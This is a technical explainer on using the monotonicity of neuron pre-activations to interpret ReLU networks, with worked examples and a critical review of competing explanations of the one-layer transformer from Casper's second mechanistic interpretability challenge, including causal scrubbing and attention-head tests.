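# Monotonicity of neuron pre-activations as a method for interpreting neural networks

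## Pre-activations, input contributions and monotonicity

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds them up, and passes a result based on the sum to later neurons. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers, but this produces only a large table of numbers, with no explanation of how they lead to those answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network has learned "at a nuts-and-bolts level", as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) puts it.

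One modest way to interpret a neural network is to look at a single neuron's pre-activation, the sum it computes before applying its activation function. Each input contributes a part of this sum, and we can check whether that contribution rises, falls or stays level as the input increases over its range. If a neuron has two inputs and both contributions rise, the neuron responds to large values of both, so we know something about where it will activate before running the network.

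The idea has no settled name, and few authors present it as a method. A researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as RGRGRG used it directly in *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2* (2023), looking for increasing and decreasing curves inside a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Most of the mathematics comes from people with other aims, such as counting the pieces of a network's function or guaranteeing that a credit model never rates an applicant as riskier for earning more.

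### The sum inside a neuron

A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ has one weight for each input, w₁ to wₙ, and one further number, the bias b. Its pre-activation is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output. The most common choice in the theory is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With weights 2 and −3 and bias 1, the inputs 4 and 2 give a pre-activation of 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the neuron outputs 3. If the second input rises to 4, the pre-activation drops to −3 and the output is 0.

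A neuron fires, or is on, when its pre-activation z is positive, and its active set is the set of inputs on which it fires. A neuron with z = 0 outputs zero, but papers classify this case differently. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) defines the neuron as on, while *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives the case a sign of its own.

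The contribution of an input is the part of the pre-activation that comes from it, and a contribution curve plots this part against the input's value. In the formula above, the contribution of x₁ is w₁x₁. Its curve is a straight line whose direction depends only on the sign of w₁, so plotting it reveals nothing new. The curves are more informative for a transformer, which treats each input as a symbol and looks up a learned list of numbers for it, called the symbol's embedding. The numbers 37 and 38 enter the network as two separate lists, so the contribution to a given neuron can be almost any function f(x), and the architecture does not force f(38) to be close to f(37). In RGRGRG's network the inputs run from 0 to 112, so each curve has 113 points. If those points rise steadily from left to right, training has encoded the order of the numbers in the weights.

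### Rising, falling and flat

A contribution f is rising over a range if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ within that range. It is falling if f(x) ≥ f(x′) under the same condition, and flat if it is constant. A rising curve may have level stretches unless it is strictly rising. A contribution is monotone if it rises throughout the range or falls throughout it. Adding "roughly" to any of these terms allows exceptions. Each term applies only to a particular range, since a curve can rise from 0 to 50 and fall from 50 to 112.

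A claim of monotonicity also depends on the order of the inputs. Suppose f takes the values −2, −1, 0.5 and 2 at the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. In numerical order, f rises. If we sort the inputs alphabetically by their English names (one, three, two, zero), the values become −1, 2, 0.5 and −2, which neither consistently rise nor consistently fall. Sorting the inputs by the values of f would make any f rise. A claim of monotonicity is therefore informative only if the order comes from somewhere else, such as the number line or the calendar, and the observer fixed it before looking at the values.

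Monotonicity is more informative when a curve has more points. Four distinct values can be ordered in 24 ways, one rising and one falling, so a randomly shuffled four-point curve will be monotone one time in 12. With ten points, the chance is about one in 1.8 million.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) defines monotonicity for functions of several inputs. A function is monotonic in a chosen group of inputs if raising any of them, with all the others held fixed, never lowers the result, and if this is true for every setting of the others. That last condition holds automatically when contributions simply add, but it is the difficult part in deeper layers.

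### Two rising contributions make a staircase

Take a neuron whose pre-activation depends on two inputs through separate contributions:

z(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + b.

A step from x to x + 1 changes z by f(x + 1) − f(x), which does not depend on y. One curve per input is therefore enough to show whether z rises or falls at each step, for every pair (x, y).

Now suppose f and g are both non-decreasing and the neuron fires at some pair (x, y). At any pair (x′, y′) with x′ ≥ x and y′ ≥ y, neither contribution is smaller, so z(x′, y′) ≥ z(x, y) > 0 and the neuron fires there too. Such an active set is called upward closed. For each x, the threshold in y is the smallest y at which the neuron fires, which means the smallest y with g(y) > −b − f(x). As x grows, the right-hand side never increases, so any y that was large enough before is still large enough. The threshold therefore falls or stays the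 same, and on a grid the edge of the active set is a staircase that never goes up as x increases.

A small example has x and y running from 0 to 3, with f = (−2, −1, 0.5, 2), g = (−1, 0, 1, 2) and b = −1. The pre-activations are:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| x = 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| x = 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x = 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

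No value of y activates the neuron at x = 0 or x = 1. The neuron activates at x = 2 when y is at least 2, and at x = 3 when y is at least 1.

If f(1) is changed from −1 to 1.5, the row for x = 1 becomes −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, and the neuron now fires there from y = 1 upwards. The thresholds for the successive rows are then none, 1, 2, 1. Because the threshold rises between x = 1 and x = 2, the active set is no longer closed upwards. The neuron fires at (1, 1) but not at (2, 1), although the second pair is at least as large in both inputs. Within each row, the neuron still fires at every y from the threshold upwards, because g is still increasing.

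The inference works in only one direction, so a perfect staircase in the firing pattern does not show that the pre-activations are increasing. For example, swapping the first two values of the original f gives (−1, −2, 0.5, 2), which decreases at first, but the neuron stays off in both rows and the active set does not change.

If f decreases and g increases, the same argument applies with the order of x reversed, and the threshold in y rises with x instead of falling. RGRGRG reported roughly this combination for neuron 632, over a selected part of its inputs.

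### The sum along a firing boundary

Let x and y vary continuously, and suppose the neuron switches on along a curve y = h(x). The pre-activation is zero there, so

f(x) + g(h(x)) = −b.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on x, so the sum of the two contributions is constant along the neuron's firing boundary. Differentiating gives f′(x) + g′(h(x)) · h′(x) = 0, so h′(x) = −f′(x) / g′(h(x)) wherever g′(h(x)) is not zero. The boundary slopes down if both contributions increase with their inputs, and up if one increases and the other decreases. Its steepness depends on the ratio of the two contributions' slopes.

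On a grid of whole numbers, the neuron's pre-activation usually jumps over zero instead of landing on it. In the example, −b is 1. At x = 2, f + g is 0.5 just before the threshold and 1.5 at it. At x = 3, f + g is 1 just before the threshold and 2 at it. A plot of f + g along such a boundary is therefore flat only to within one step of g.

RGRGRG derived the condition from the plots. The rule used to label the network's training data includes the line X + Y = 133, and for neuron 877 both curves roughly rise over the inputs that matter for this line. Adding the Y curve's value at 133 − X to the X curve gave a flatter curve than the X curve alone. RGRGRG reasoned that points on the line should lie near the neuron's switching point, so the sum should be roughly constant, and the bias would account for a constant other than zero. Using 134 − X looked flatter still, and RGRGRG could not rule out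 an off-by-one error.

I would not rely too heavily on the plot, because the equation holds along the neuron's own boundary. This differs from the boundary of a label, which many neurons may produce together.

According to the post, neuron 877 fires somewhat past the label's line. If the sum were constant along that line at a value other than −b, the pre-activation would also be constant along it but would not change sign there.

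The sum can also be level without rising curves. For any f, setting g(y) = −b − f(133 − y) makes the pre-activation z(x, y) = f(x) − f(133 − y), which is zero everywhere on the line x + y = 133. If f is strictly rising, z is positive exactly when x + y > 133, so the neuron separates the two sides perfectly, however unevenly f rises. If f both rises and falls, z is still zero on the line, but it is also zero wherever else f(x) = f(133 − y), and the neuron can switch on or off there. An analyst therefore needs both a level sum and a rising curve to show that a neuron implements such a boundary.

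### Deeper layers: regions and paths

A neuron in a later layer receives the outputs of earlier ReLU neurons, which may already combine x and y, so its pre-activation can't in general be written as f(x) + g(y). A linear region is a set of inputs over which the same ReLU neurons are on. Within a linear region, the neurons that are on output their pre-activations unchanged and the others output zero. The only remaining operations are multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so the later neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

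Sudjianto and colleagues derive the coefficients in closed form by writing each layer's on/off pattern as a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros and multiplying these matrices with the weight matrices. Their toy network has two inputs and hidden layers of two and four neurons. These six neurons could form 64 on/off patterns, but the network divides its input square into 22 regions.

Now move along one input and hold the rest fixed. The route crosses one region after another, so the pre-activation is a chain of straight segments. The slope of each segment comes from the paths that lead from the input to the neuron. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, assign to each path the product of the weights along it, and count the path as active only if every neuron on it is on. For a pre-activation,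 the neuron at the end of the path does not itself have to be on. This gives

slope of z in x = sum, over the active paths from x to the neuron, of the product of the weights on each path.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) bases an interpretability method on the same decomposition. The method uses a separate linear model for each path, and this model is non-zero only when the path is active.

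The smallest instructive case has one input and two hidden neurons:

z = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

Below x = 0 neither hidden neuron is active, so the slope of z is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the path through ReLU(x) is active, with weight product 1, so z rises from 0 to 1. Above 1 the other path is also active, with weight product −2, so the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. There z falls, passing 0 at x = 2 and reaching −1 at x = 3. So z is not monotone in x, even though each hidden neuron's contribution to it is.

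This function, compressed to half its width, is the hat function that the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses to show how quickly bends can multiply with depth. Composing n copies of the hat function produces 2ⁿ⁻¹ spikes, so ten layers of two neurons each can make a pre-activation rise and fall 512 times as a single input varies. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) proved the same doubling for a family of one-peaked functions.

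Many reversals require large weights as well as many layers. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that stacking a hat of half the height or less adds no new peaks. The unsqueezed z above is an example. Over the range from 0 to 2 its values lie between 0 and 1, and z leaves every number between 0 and 1 unchanged, so feeding z into itself changes nothing. Doubling its height is enough to produce a second peak.

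### When the direction depends on the other inputs

Let a second input y feed into the second hidden neuron of the example:

z = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1).

As x increases from 0 to 3, the behaviour of z depends on y. When y = −3, the second hidden neuron stays off and z rises throughout. When y = 0, z rises until x = 1 and then falls, as in the earlier example. When y = 1, the second hidden neuron turns on as soon as x exceeds 0, and z falls throughout. The weights are the same in all three cases. If an analyst plots z against x at one value of y, the curve is evidence about that value, and about other values only to the extent that the same paths stay active. Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to compute similar functions, which is reasonable to hope for when changes in y are small but is not guaranteed.

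The shape of the active set also becomes less constrained with depth. For a first-layer neuron that receives plain numbers, the firing boundary is a straight line, or a flat plane in higher dimensions. In later layers, as Gaines and Bi explain, the boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, and it can even split into separate parts. In one of their illustrations, with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second, the second-layer neuron's boundary is a closed ring, and the neuron is off inside it and on outside. Along a straight line through the middle, the neuron is on, then off, then on again, so it can't be described over the whole plane as always rising or always falling with each of its two inputs.

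Plotting a network's output against one input at a time can miss violations of monotonicity that appear when several inputs change together, because each plot covers only points that differ from the starting point in a single input. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people with criminal records will reoffend, in which four of the 13 inputs should only raise the predicted risk. At one data point they plotted the output against each of the four, and every curve looked monotone. They then found another point, no higher on any of the four inputs and identical on the rest, to which the network gave a higher risk score.

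If every path from x to the neuron has a non-negative product of weights, the pre-activation never decreases as x increases, whatever the other inputs are. This is because its slope in x is always a sum of non-negative terms, whichever neurons are on. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, and a path can also contain an even number of negative weights. For example, −ReLU(−x) never decreases in x, because the two negative weights on its only path have a positive product.

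The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. If the 2 in the worked example is replaced by ½, z = ReLU(x) − ½ ReLU(x − 1) has slope 0, then 1, then ½, so it never falls, even though one path has a negative product. Liu and colleagues found many such paths in four trained networks that their procedure had certified as monotone. Between 28 and 43 per cent of the paths they counted were negative, including 42,972 out of 100,000 in the largest network. Requiring non-negative weights would also exclude many monotone functions. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot even approximate the maximum of two numbers, which is monotone in both. An analyst who finds negative paths has therefore learned very little about whether the curve rises or falls, and has to add up the products of the active paths or use a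 proof method designed for whole networks.

### Size, threshold and effect on the output

Two curves can have the same direction but differ a hundredfold in height. Scaling f in the grid example to a tenth of its size gives (−0.2, −0.1, 0.05, 0.2), which still rises, but the thresholds in y for x = 0 to 3 change from none, none, 2, 1 to 3, 3, 2, 2. The input x now has much less effect on when the neuron fires.

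Gonon and colleagues point out that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. (The bias must be multiplied along with the incoming weights.) This rescaling changes the height of a contribution curve, so the height means little until one compares it with the neuron's other contributions or takes the outgoing weights into account. The rescaling doesn't change the curve's direction, which is an advantage of using direction to interpret a neuron.

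The direction also does not determine the threshold, which depends on the bias. In the grid example, f + g ranges from −3 to 4, so the neuron never fires on the grid if the bias is −4 or lower and always fires if the bias is above 3. The two contribution curves are the same in either case.

The neuron's effect on the network's output depends on its outgoing paths. Where the neuron is off, a rising contribution has no effect on later layers. For example, in the original grid, going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the pre-activation by 1 in every column, but the neuron's output stays at zero. Where the neuron is on, the sign of its influence depends on its outgoing weights, which the contribution curves don't include. RGRGRG's neuron 877 has roughly rising curves for both X and Y over the selected inputs, but its effect on the final choice is negative, so larger values of X and Y on those inputs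 push the network towards the answer "false".

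## A transformer trained on a hidden labelling rule

The network in which RGRGRG found rising and falling curves was made as a puzzle. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a short program that labels pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 with a 0 or a 1. He trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs and released the network, but kept the program secret. Solvers had to recover the program from the network and explain how the network worked. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains that researchers in this field often choose to explain networks that suit their tools, so he wanted a task that the solver had not picked.

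Two explanations of the network appeared that year. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published theirs first, and Casper accepted it with a reservation. RGRGRG disagreed with much of their explanation in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, published in July. Only RGRGRG used the direction of contribution curves as a main piece of evidence, though Heimersheim and Hobbhahn noticed a roughly rising curve in passing.

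### The rule

Casper's program keeps a score, which starts at 0, and goes through four steps:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Compute x to the power 1.5, drop the fraction, divide by 8 and keep the remainder r. Add r − 5.
4. If x + y < 133 and the score is now below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise.

When x = 16, x^1.5 is 64, which leaves no remainder, so step 3 adds −5 to the score. At y = 0 and y = 1, step 2 applies but step 1 does not. The score is −7, step 4 raises it to −1.5, and the label is 0. From y = 2 to y = 48, steps 1 and 2 both apply, so step 4 raises the score from −4 to 1.5, and the label is 1. From y = 49, step 2 no longer applies. The score is −2, which is too high for step 4 to apply, so the label is 0 again.

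RGRGRG draws the labels on a grid with x down the side and y across the top, so each x is a row. Every row has a single label throughout, switches once in either direction, or switches twice in either direction, which makes six possible patterns. The switches happen at the boundaries x² = 200√y, y² = 600√x and x + y = 133.

From row 64 onwards step 1 never applies, and the remainder r settles what kind of row it is:

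| Remainder r | Labels along the row, for x ≥ 64 |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 4 | 0 throughout |
| 2 or 3 | 1 while x + y < 133, then 0 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 while y² < 600√x, then 1 |
| 7 | 1 throughout |

The remainder jumps up and down as x grows, so neighbouring rows can differ in kind. For example, row 101 has label 1 throughout, rows 102 and 103 switch from 0 to 1, row 104 has label 0 throughout, and rows 105 to 108 switch from 1 to 0. A neuron that handles only one kind of row needs a contribution from x that is high on those rows and low on the rows between them, so that contribution cannot be monotone over all 113 values of x.

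### The network

The network receives x, y and a third symbol that never changes, and it gives its answer at the third position. It turns each symbol into an embedding of 128 numbers. An attention layer then copies information from the positions of x and y to the third position. Each of the layer's eight heads takes a weighted average over the three positions, and the weights are called the head's attention. The result is added to the residual stream, the list of 128 numbers that later layers read from and add to. Then 1,024 ReLU neurons process the stream, and their outputs determine whether the answer is 0 or 1.

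Casper reported 97.27 per cent accuracy on the half of the pairs held out of training. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn measured 98.6 per cent accuracy over all 12,769 pairs, or about 180 errors. The errors lie near the curved boundaries. RGRGRG found no errors in rows with a single label, some in rows where the label switches once, and more in rows where it switches twice.

### Extended embeddings

To draw a contribution curve for one of the 1,024 neurons, we need to write its pre-activation as f(x) + g(y) plus a constant. The attention layer does not quite allow this. A head computes the score for x's position from x and the score for y's position from y, but it then scales the scores so that the three weights add up to one. A higher score for y therefore leaves less weight for x, so x's contribution also depends on y.

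Both explanations get round the problem by replacing each head's attention with its average over all pairs. The weights are then constants and the pre-activation splits exactly. For a given neuron,

f(x) = sum over heads of (average attention to the first position) × (embedding of x × value matrix × output matrix × the neuron's input weights).

The value and output matrices determine what a head copies and how it writes the copy into the residual stream. The formula for g(y) is the same, except that it uses the average attention to the second position. RGRGRG calls these curves extended embeddings, a term taken from Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who stopped at the residual stream, before multiplying by the neurons' input weights. In this report's terms, they are contribution curves under average attention. Each neuron has one for x, one for y and one for the third symbol, which never changes,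 so its curve only shifts the constant.

The approximation noticeably changes the network's answers. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran the network with average attention, it gave the same answer as the original on 92.9 per cent of pairs. It gave a different answer on the other 900 or so, five times as many as the original network gets wrong.

### Four neurons

RGRGRG believes that the network uses x to determine the type of row and roughly where its label switches, then compares y with that point. In row 30, the label changes from 0 to 1 between y = 20 and y = 21. One neuron could compute roughly y − 20.5, which is positive to the right of the switch, and push the answer towards 1. Another could compute 20.5 − y and push the answer towards 0 on the left.

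The post illustrates this with four neurons. To see what each one does, RGRGRG multiplied its output by its effect on the final choice between 1 and 0 and plotted the product over the whole grid:

- Neuron 877 pushes towards 0 over the right-hand part of some rows.
- Neuron 397 pushes towards 0 over the left-hand part of some rows.
- Neuron 632 pushes towards 1 over the right-hand part.
- Neuron 78 pushes towards 1 along whole rows, though more weakly than the other three.

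Adding these effects together can make all six patterns. For example, a row that goes from 1 to 0 combines the push towards 1 along the whole row with a push towards 0 on the right that is twice as strong. RGRGRG then sorted every neuron whose effect exceeded a modest size into families resembling these four, plus a small family that pushes towards 1 on the left.

In one test, RGRGRG set the outputs of the other 1,020 neurons to zero, along with everything that reaches the answer without passing through a neuron, and added up the contributions of the remaining four. The sign of the total agreed with the full network on 98.7 per cent of pairs. This shows that neurons with these four roles are nearly enough to reproduce the network's answers. It does not show that these four account for most of the intact network's computation, because RGRGRG chose them deliberately from about 45 billion possible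 sets of four. The results are weakest for rows with two switches, most of which the post describes as a mess.

However, the 98.7 per cent figure is not evidence that the contribution curves are monotonic. The test used the neurons' real outputs, computed with real attention, and would have given the same figure if every curve had been jagged. A neuron needs to fire in the right places, and the grid example in the previous section showed that a curve can fall where the neuron is off without changing where it fires.

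### Masks and directions

Neuron 877's X curve looks chaotic when plotted over all 113 values, as expected if the neuron handles only one kind of row. RGRGRG therefore built masks, each highlighting the rows where the rule behaves in a particular way at the three boundaries. Mask 9 selects rows that change from 1 to 0 at the line x + y = 133 and do not change at the other two boundaries. On these rows, neuron 877's X curve is positive and roughly increasing, and it includes some of its highest values. Another mask selects rows that change from 0 to 1 at y² = 600√x. Neuron 877 would be harmful on these rows, and its X curve is negative on all of them.

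The same check also worked for neurons 397 and 78. Neuron 397's values are positive on the rows that start with 0 and then switch, and negative on the mask 9 rows. Neuron 78's values are positive on rows labelled 1 throughout and negative on rows labelled 0 throughout. This agreement in sign is probably the best evidence in the post that the X curves encode the kind of row.

For direction, RGRGRG reported the following:

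| Neuron | Effect on the answer | Y curve | X curve on the selected rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 877 | towards 0, on the right | roughly rising | roughly rising |
| 397 | towards 0, on the left | roughly falling | could not be classified |
| 632 | towards 1, on the right | roughly rising | roughly falling |

Neuron 78 is missing because it acts along whole rows and has little use for y. Its Y curve is small and irregular.

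The directions of the curves fit the neurons' roles. A neuron that should be on towards the right of a row should have a rising Y curve. Along the line x + y = 133, the switch moves left as x grows, so neuron 877 should turn on earlier in later rows and its X curve should rise. Along x² = 200√y, the switch moves right as x grows, so neuron 632's X curve should fall.

"Roughly rising" and "roughly falling" each describe about a dozen points, selected from 113. According to the rule, mask 9 can contain only eleven rows (72, 77, 80, 87, 92, 97, 98, 105, 106, 107 and 108). For neuron 632, RGRGRG reported the falling trend between rows 20 and 40, where thirteen rows (23 to 34 and 40) switch from 0 to 1 only at x² = 200√y.

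Selecting points can be legitimate, because the masks come from the rule and the order comes from the number line, and neither depends on the heights of the curve. But an analyst with many masks and 1,024 neurons to choose from can find a trend by luck, and the post does not report how many of the other neurons in each family show the same directions. Making the masks also requires knowing the rule. RGRGRG knew it because Casper had already published it, but someone working on the original puzzle would have seen only the chaotic curve.

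RGRGRG expected neuron 397's X curve to rise over the selected rows, but thought it looked vaguely decreasing and put question marks in the table. The rule helps explain the difficulty. Over the relevant rows, 41 to 103, the boundary y² = 600√x moves only from about column 62 to about column 78, a quarter of a column per row. The X curve would therefore have to rise only about a quarter as steeply as the Y curve falls, and a little noise can hide such a slope. RGRGRG also observed that the network had learned a boundary closer to a vertical line. If so, a flat curve would correctly describe the network, although it would not match the rule.

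The same calculation fits neuron 632 less well. Between rows 23 and 34, its boundary moves by about two and a half columns per row, so if the Y curve is roughly straight, the X curve should fall more than twice as steeply as the Y curve rises. This should be the clearest trend of the three, but RGRGRG found the pattern weaker in neuron 632 than in neuron 877.

### Adding the two curves along a boundary

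RGRGRG added neuron 877's X and Y curves along the line x + y = 133, and the sum was flatter than the X curve alone. The relevant points are the mask 9 rows, so the sum pairs row 72 with column 61 and row 108 with column 25. For neuron 632, RGRGRG solved x² = 200√y to get y = x⁴/40,000, rounded y up, and added the Y curve's value at that point to the X curve. The highlighted points again looked flatter. RGRGRG took both results as a sign that the curves work together to approximate the rule's boundaries, "very roughly" for neuron 632.

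However, the sum would probably have flattened whether or not the neuron had learned the line x + y = 133. As x increases, 133 − x decreases, so we read the rising Y curve backwards, as a falling one. Adding a falling series to a rising one of similar size gives something flatter than either, whatever produced them. Since we already know that both curves of neuron 877 roughly rise, the flat sum shows only that they rise at similar rates. The line requires equal rates, so this is some evidence that the neuron has learned it, but much less than confirmation.

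A flat sum also doesn't show which line the neuron has learned. Suppose both curves are straight with the same slope a, so that f(x) = ax and g(y) = ay. Then f(x) + g(c − x) = ac, which doesn't depend on x, whatever the value of c. The test would come out flat along x + y = 133, x + y = 134 and x + y = 100. This largely answers RGRGRG's worry that 134 looked flatter than 133. If the curves are roughly straight but noisy, changing c by one pairs each x with slightly different noise, and over eleven points one value of c will look flatter than its neighbour by chance. Locating the boundary requires adding the neuron's bias and the third symbol's contribution and finding where the total crosses zero, which the post does not do.

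By RGRGRG's recipe, neuron 877's boundary should differ from the label's. In a row that goes from 1 to 0, neurons like 78 push towards 1 along the whole row. The answer changes only where the push towards 0 becomes stronger, and by then neuron 877 must already be on, which fits the overshoot in the post's plots. If the push towards 1 is equally strong in every row, the sum of neuron 877's curves is still level along the line. If its strength varies from row to row, the sum need not be level, even in a network that follows the recipe perfectly.

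### Two directions and an AND

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also began by fixing the attention, but they looked at the residual stream just before the neurons. They applied principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, and found that two directions in the stream, which they called α and β, already separated the pairs labelled 0 from the pairs labelled 1. A rule that answers 1 when the stream's value along α and its value along β both exceed a threshold, and 0 otherwise, reproduced 97.4 per cent of the full network's answers and 97.9 per cent of its answers under average attention. In their view, the 1,024 neurons do little more than compute this AND.

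With average attention, the value along each direction is again the sum of one curve for x and one for y. Four lists of 114 numbers therefore describe most of what the network computes from its inputs. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn built the AND from these lists and fixed thresholds, the result matched the full network on 91.5 per cent of pairs. They noticed that in the y list for β, low values of y contribute negatively and high values positively, but they interpreted the four lists as a compressed memory of the training data rather than as parts of an equation.

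The two explanations are closer than their authors' disagreement suggests. A neuron's contribution curve is what we get by multiplying the residual stream by the neuron's input weights. If only two directions in the stream matter, then every neuron's X curve is approximately

f(x) ≈ p · A(x) + q · B(x),

where A and B are the same two curves for all neurons, and p and q are two numbers that belong to the neuron. Neither explanation draws this conclusion, but it would account for RGRGRG's families of similar-looking neurons. It would also weaken the table of directions. The rising Y curves of neurons 877 and 632 and the falling one of neuron 397 may all be largely one curve, multiplied by a positive number in two cases and a negative number in the other, and in that case they are closer to one observation than to three.

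### Causal scrubbing

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their explanation with *Causal Scrubbing*, a method from the research organisation Redwood Research. An explanation of a network implies that certain internal values are interchangeable. If a value matters only because it encodes whether x is greater than 3, we should be able to replace it with the value the network computes for any other input in which x is greater than 3, without hurting performance. If a value does not matter at all, we can take its replacement from any input. The method repeatedly makes all the replacements that the explanation allows, choosing them at random, and measures how much performance drops.

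Such swaps at least use values that the network does produce, and Redwood Research prefers them to setting a value to zero or to its average. Those alternatives can put the network in a state that no real input produces, with unpredictable effects on performance, and they remove variation that the network may rely on.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their AND with three kinds of swap. The first replaced the stream's other 126 dimensions with values from random pairs. The second replaced the value along α, or along β, with one from another pair on the same side of the threshold. The third applied where one of the two conditions failed, so that the AND was already false, and replaced the other value freely. With all the swaps together, the full network scored about 94 per cent, against 98.6 per cent for the untouched network. They describe the 94 per cent in one place as agreement with the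 original network and in another as agreement with the rule. They attributed the loss partly to using two directions where three would have been better, and partly to treating each direction as a simple yes or no.

This is a good result for a test that has proved hard to satisfy. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes networks trained specifically to be easy to explain, but still concedes that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing".

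RGRGRG raised the possibility that the new mechanism is right and the earlier one is wrong, which would mean that causal scrubbing approved a wrong explanation. Redwood Research states that the method does not eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* constructs examples. In one, the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ, the model returns the first digit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The model is right half the time both before and after the swaps, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Improvements on some inputs cancel losses on others, which is more likely when the model performs badly. Casper's network is right on 98.6 per cent of pairs, so little cancellation of this kind can occur.

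*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out another limitation that seems more relevant, which is that the method cannot distinguish between two hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour, such as two ways of sorting a list. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested a claim about what happens between the residual stream and the answer. RGRGRG's neurons could compute the AND, in which case both explanations can be largely true.

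Causal scrubbing also cannot test whether a curve rises or falls, because it checks which inputs are interchangeable, not how they are ordered. To test the hypothesis that an internal value encodes x, it replaces that value with values from other pairs with the same x. The test does not depend on whether the value rises steadily with x or jumps up and down. The 94 per cent is therefore not evidence for or against RGRGRG's rising and falling curves.

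### Is the attention noise?

The explanations do conflict on attention. With average attention, the network still gave the original answer 92.9 per cent of the time, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected to find nothing of interest in how attention varies from pair to pair. They guessed that the variation was essentially random and that the rest of the network had learned to work despite it.

RGRGRG reproduced the 92.9 per cent and then let the heads vary again, one at a time:

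| Heads free to vary | Agreement with the original network |
|---|---|
| none | 92.9% |
| head 2 only | 97.1% |
| head 4 only | 95.4% |
| any one of the other six | 92.9% to 93.3% |
| heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Heads 2 and 4 together recover six of the 7.1 points lost to averaging, and none of the other heads recovers more than 0.4 on its own. RGRGRG's working hypothesis is that these two heads, mainly head 2, carry a noisy version of y to the third position. Other measurements fit this. All of the eight heads except head 2 favour the position of x over that of y. RGRGRG also trained a simple classifier to read the inputs from the residual stream after attention, and the classifier recovered x every time but y only 78 per cent of the time.

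The standards for such experiments have since become stricter. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the cruder practice of setting one head's output to zero. It argues that a causal claim needs a continuous measure that is not already near its limit, and matched controls on data that was not used to choose the head. RGRGRG's table partly provides such controls, because it reports results for all eight heads. However, it counts only changed answers, and RGRGRG chose heads 2 and 4 using the same pairs that produced the final 98.9 per cent. The gap between 97.1 and 93.3 per cent is too wide for this to be a serious worry.

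The variation in heads 2 and 4 therefore affects the network's answers, and the view that attention contains nothing of interest looks too strong. But the experiment does not show what the variation is for. Restoring it would also restore the answers if the neurons had merely adapted to random quirks in those two heads, which would be consistent with Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's guess.

If RGRGRG is right about head 2, much of the information about y arrives through variation in attention, which RGRGRG's curves leave out because the extended embeddings use average attention. RGRGRG notes that heads 2 and 4 attend somewhat more to larger numbers, so the true contribution of y might rise more or less clearly than the plotted curve, depending on the sign of what these heads copy. One could check this by computing the contribution with real attention for every pair, but RGRGRG did not report doing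 so.

### A transformer with weights set by hand

As an independent check, RGRGRG built a transformer by hand, without any training, that works in the proposed way. *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023) describes this network, which was made over a weekend at a hackathon in July 2023 and which the post presents as RGRGRG's own work. One attention head copies y to the third position and another copies x. The contribution of y is y itself, a straight rising line, and x supplies the switching points.

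In row 40, for example, the label changes from 0 to 1 between y = 64 and y = 65, so Goldstein stored 64.5 for x = 40. A neuron computes y − 64.5, which is −0.5 at y = 64 and 0.5 at y = 65. Neurons that act on the left of a switch compute the switching point minus y instead. There are 26 neurons, eight for each of the three boundaries and two for rows with a single label. The network reproduces Casper's rule on every pair.

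The exercise exposed a gap in the hypothesis. The original design gave wrong answers in rows with two switches, because the neurons for the middle of a row outweighed those for its ends. Goldstein had to separate the two cases and give the neurons for the ends a hundred times the weight. A written description of the mechanism would probably not have revealed this problem.

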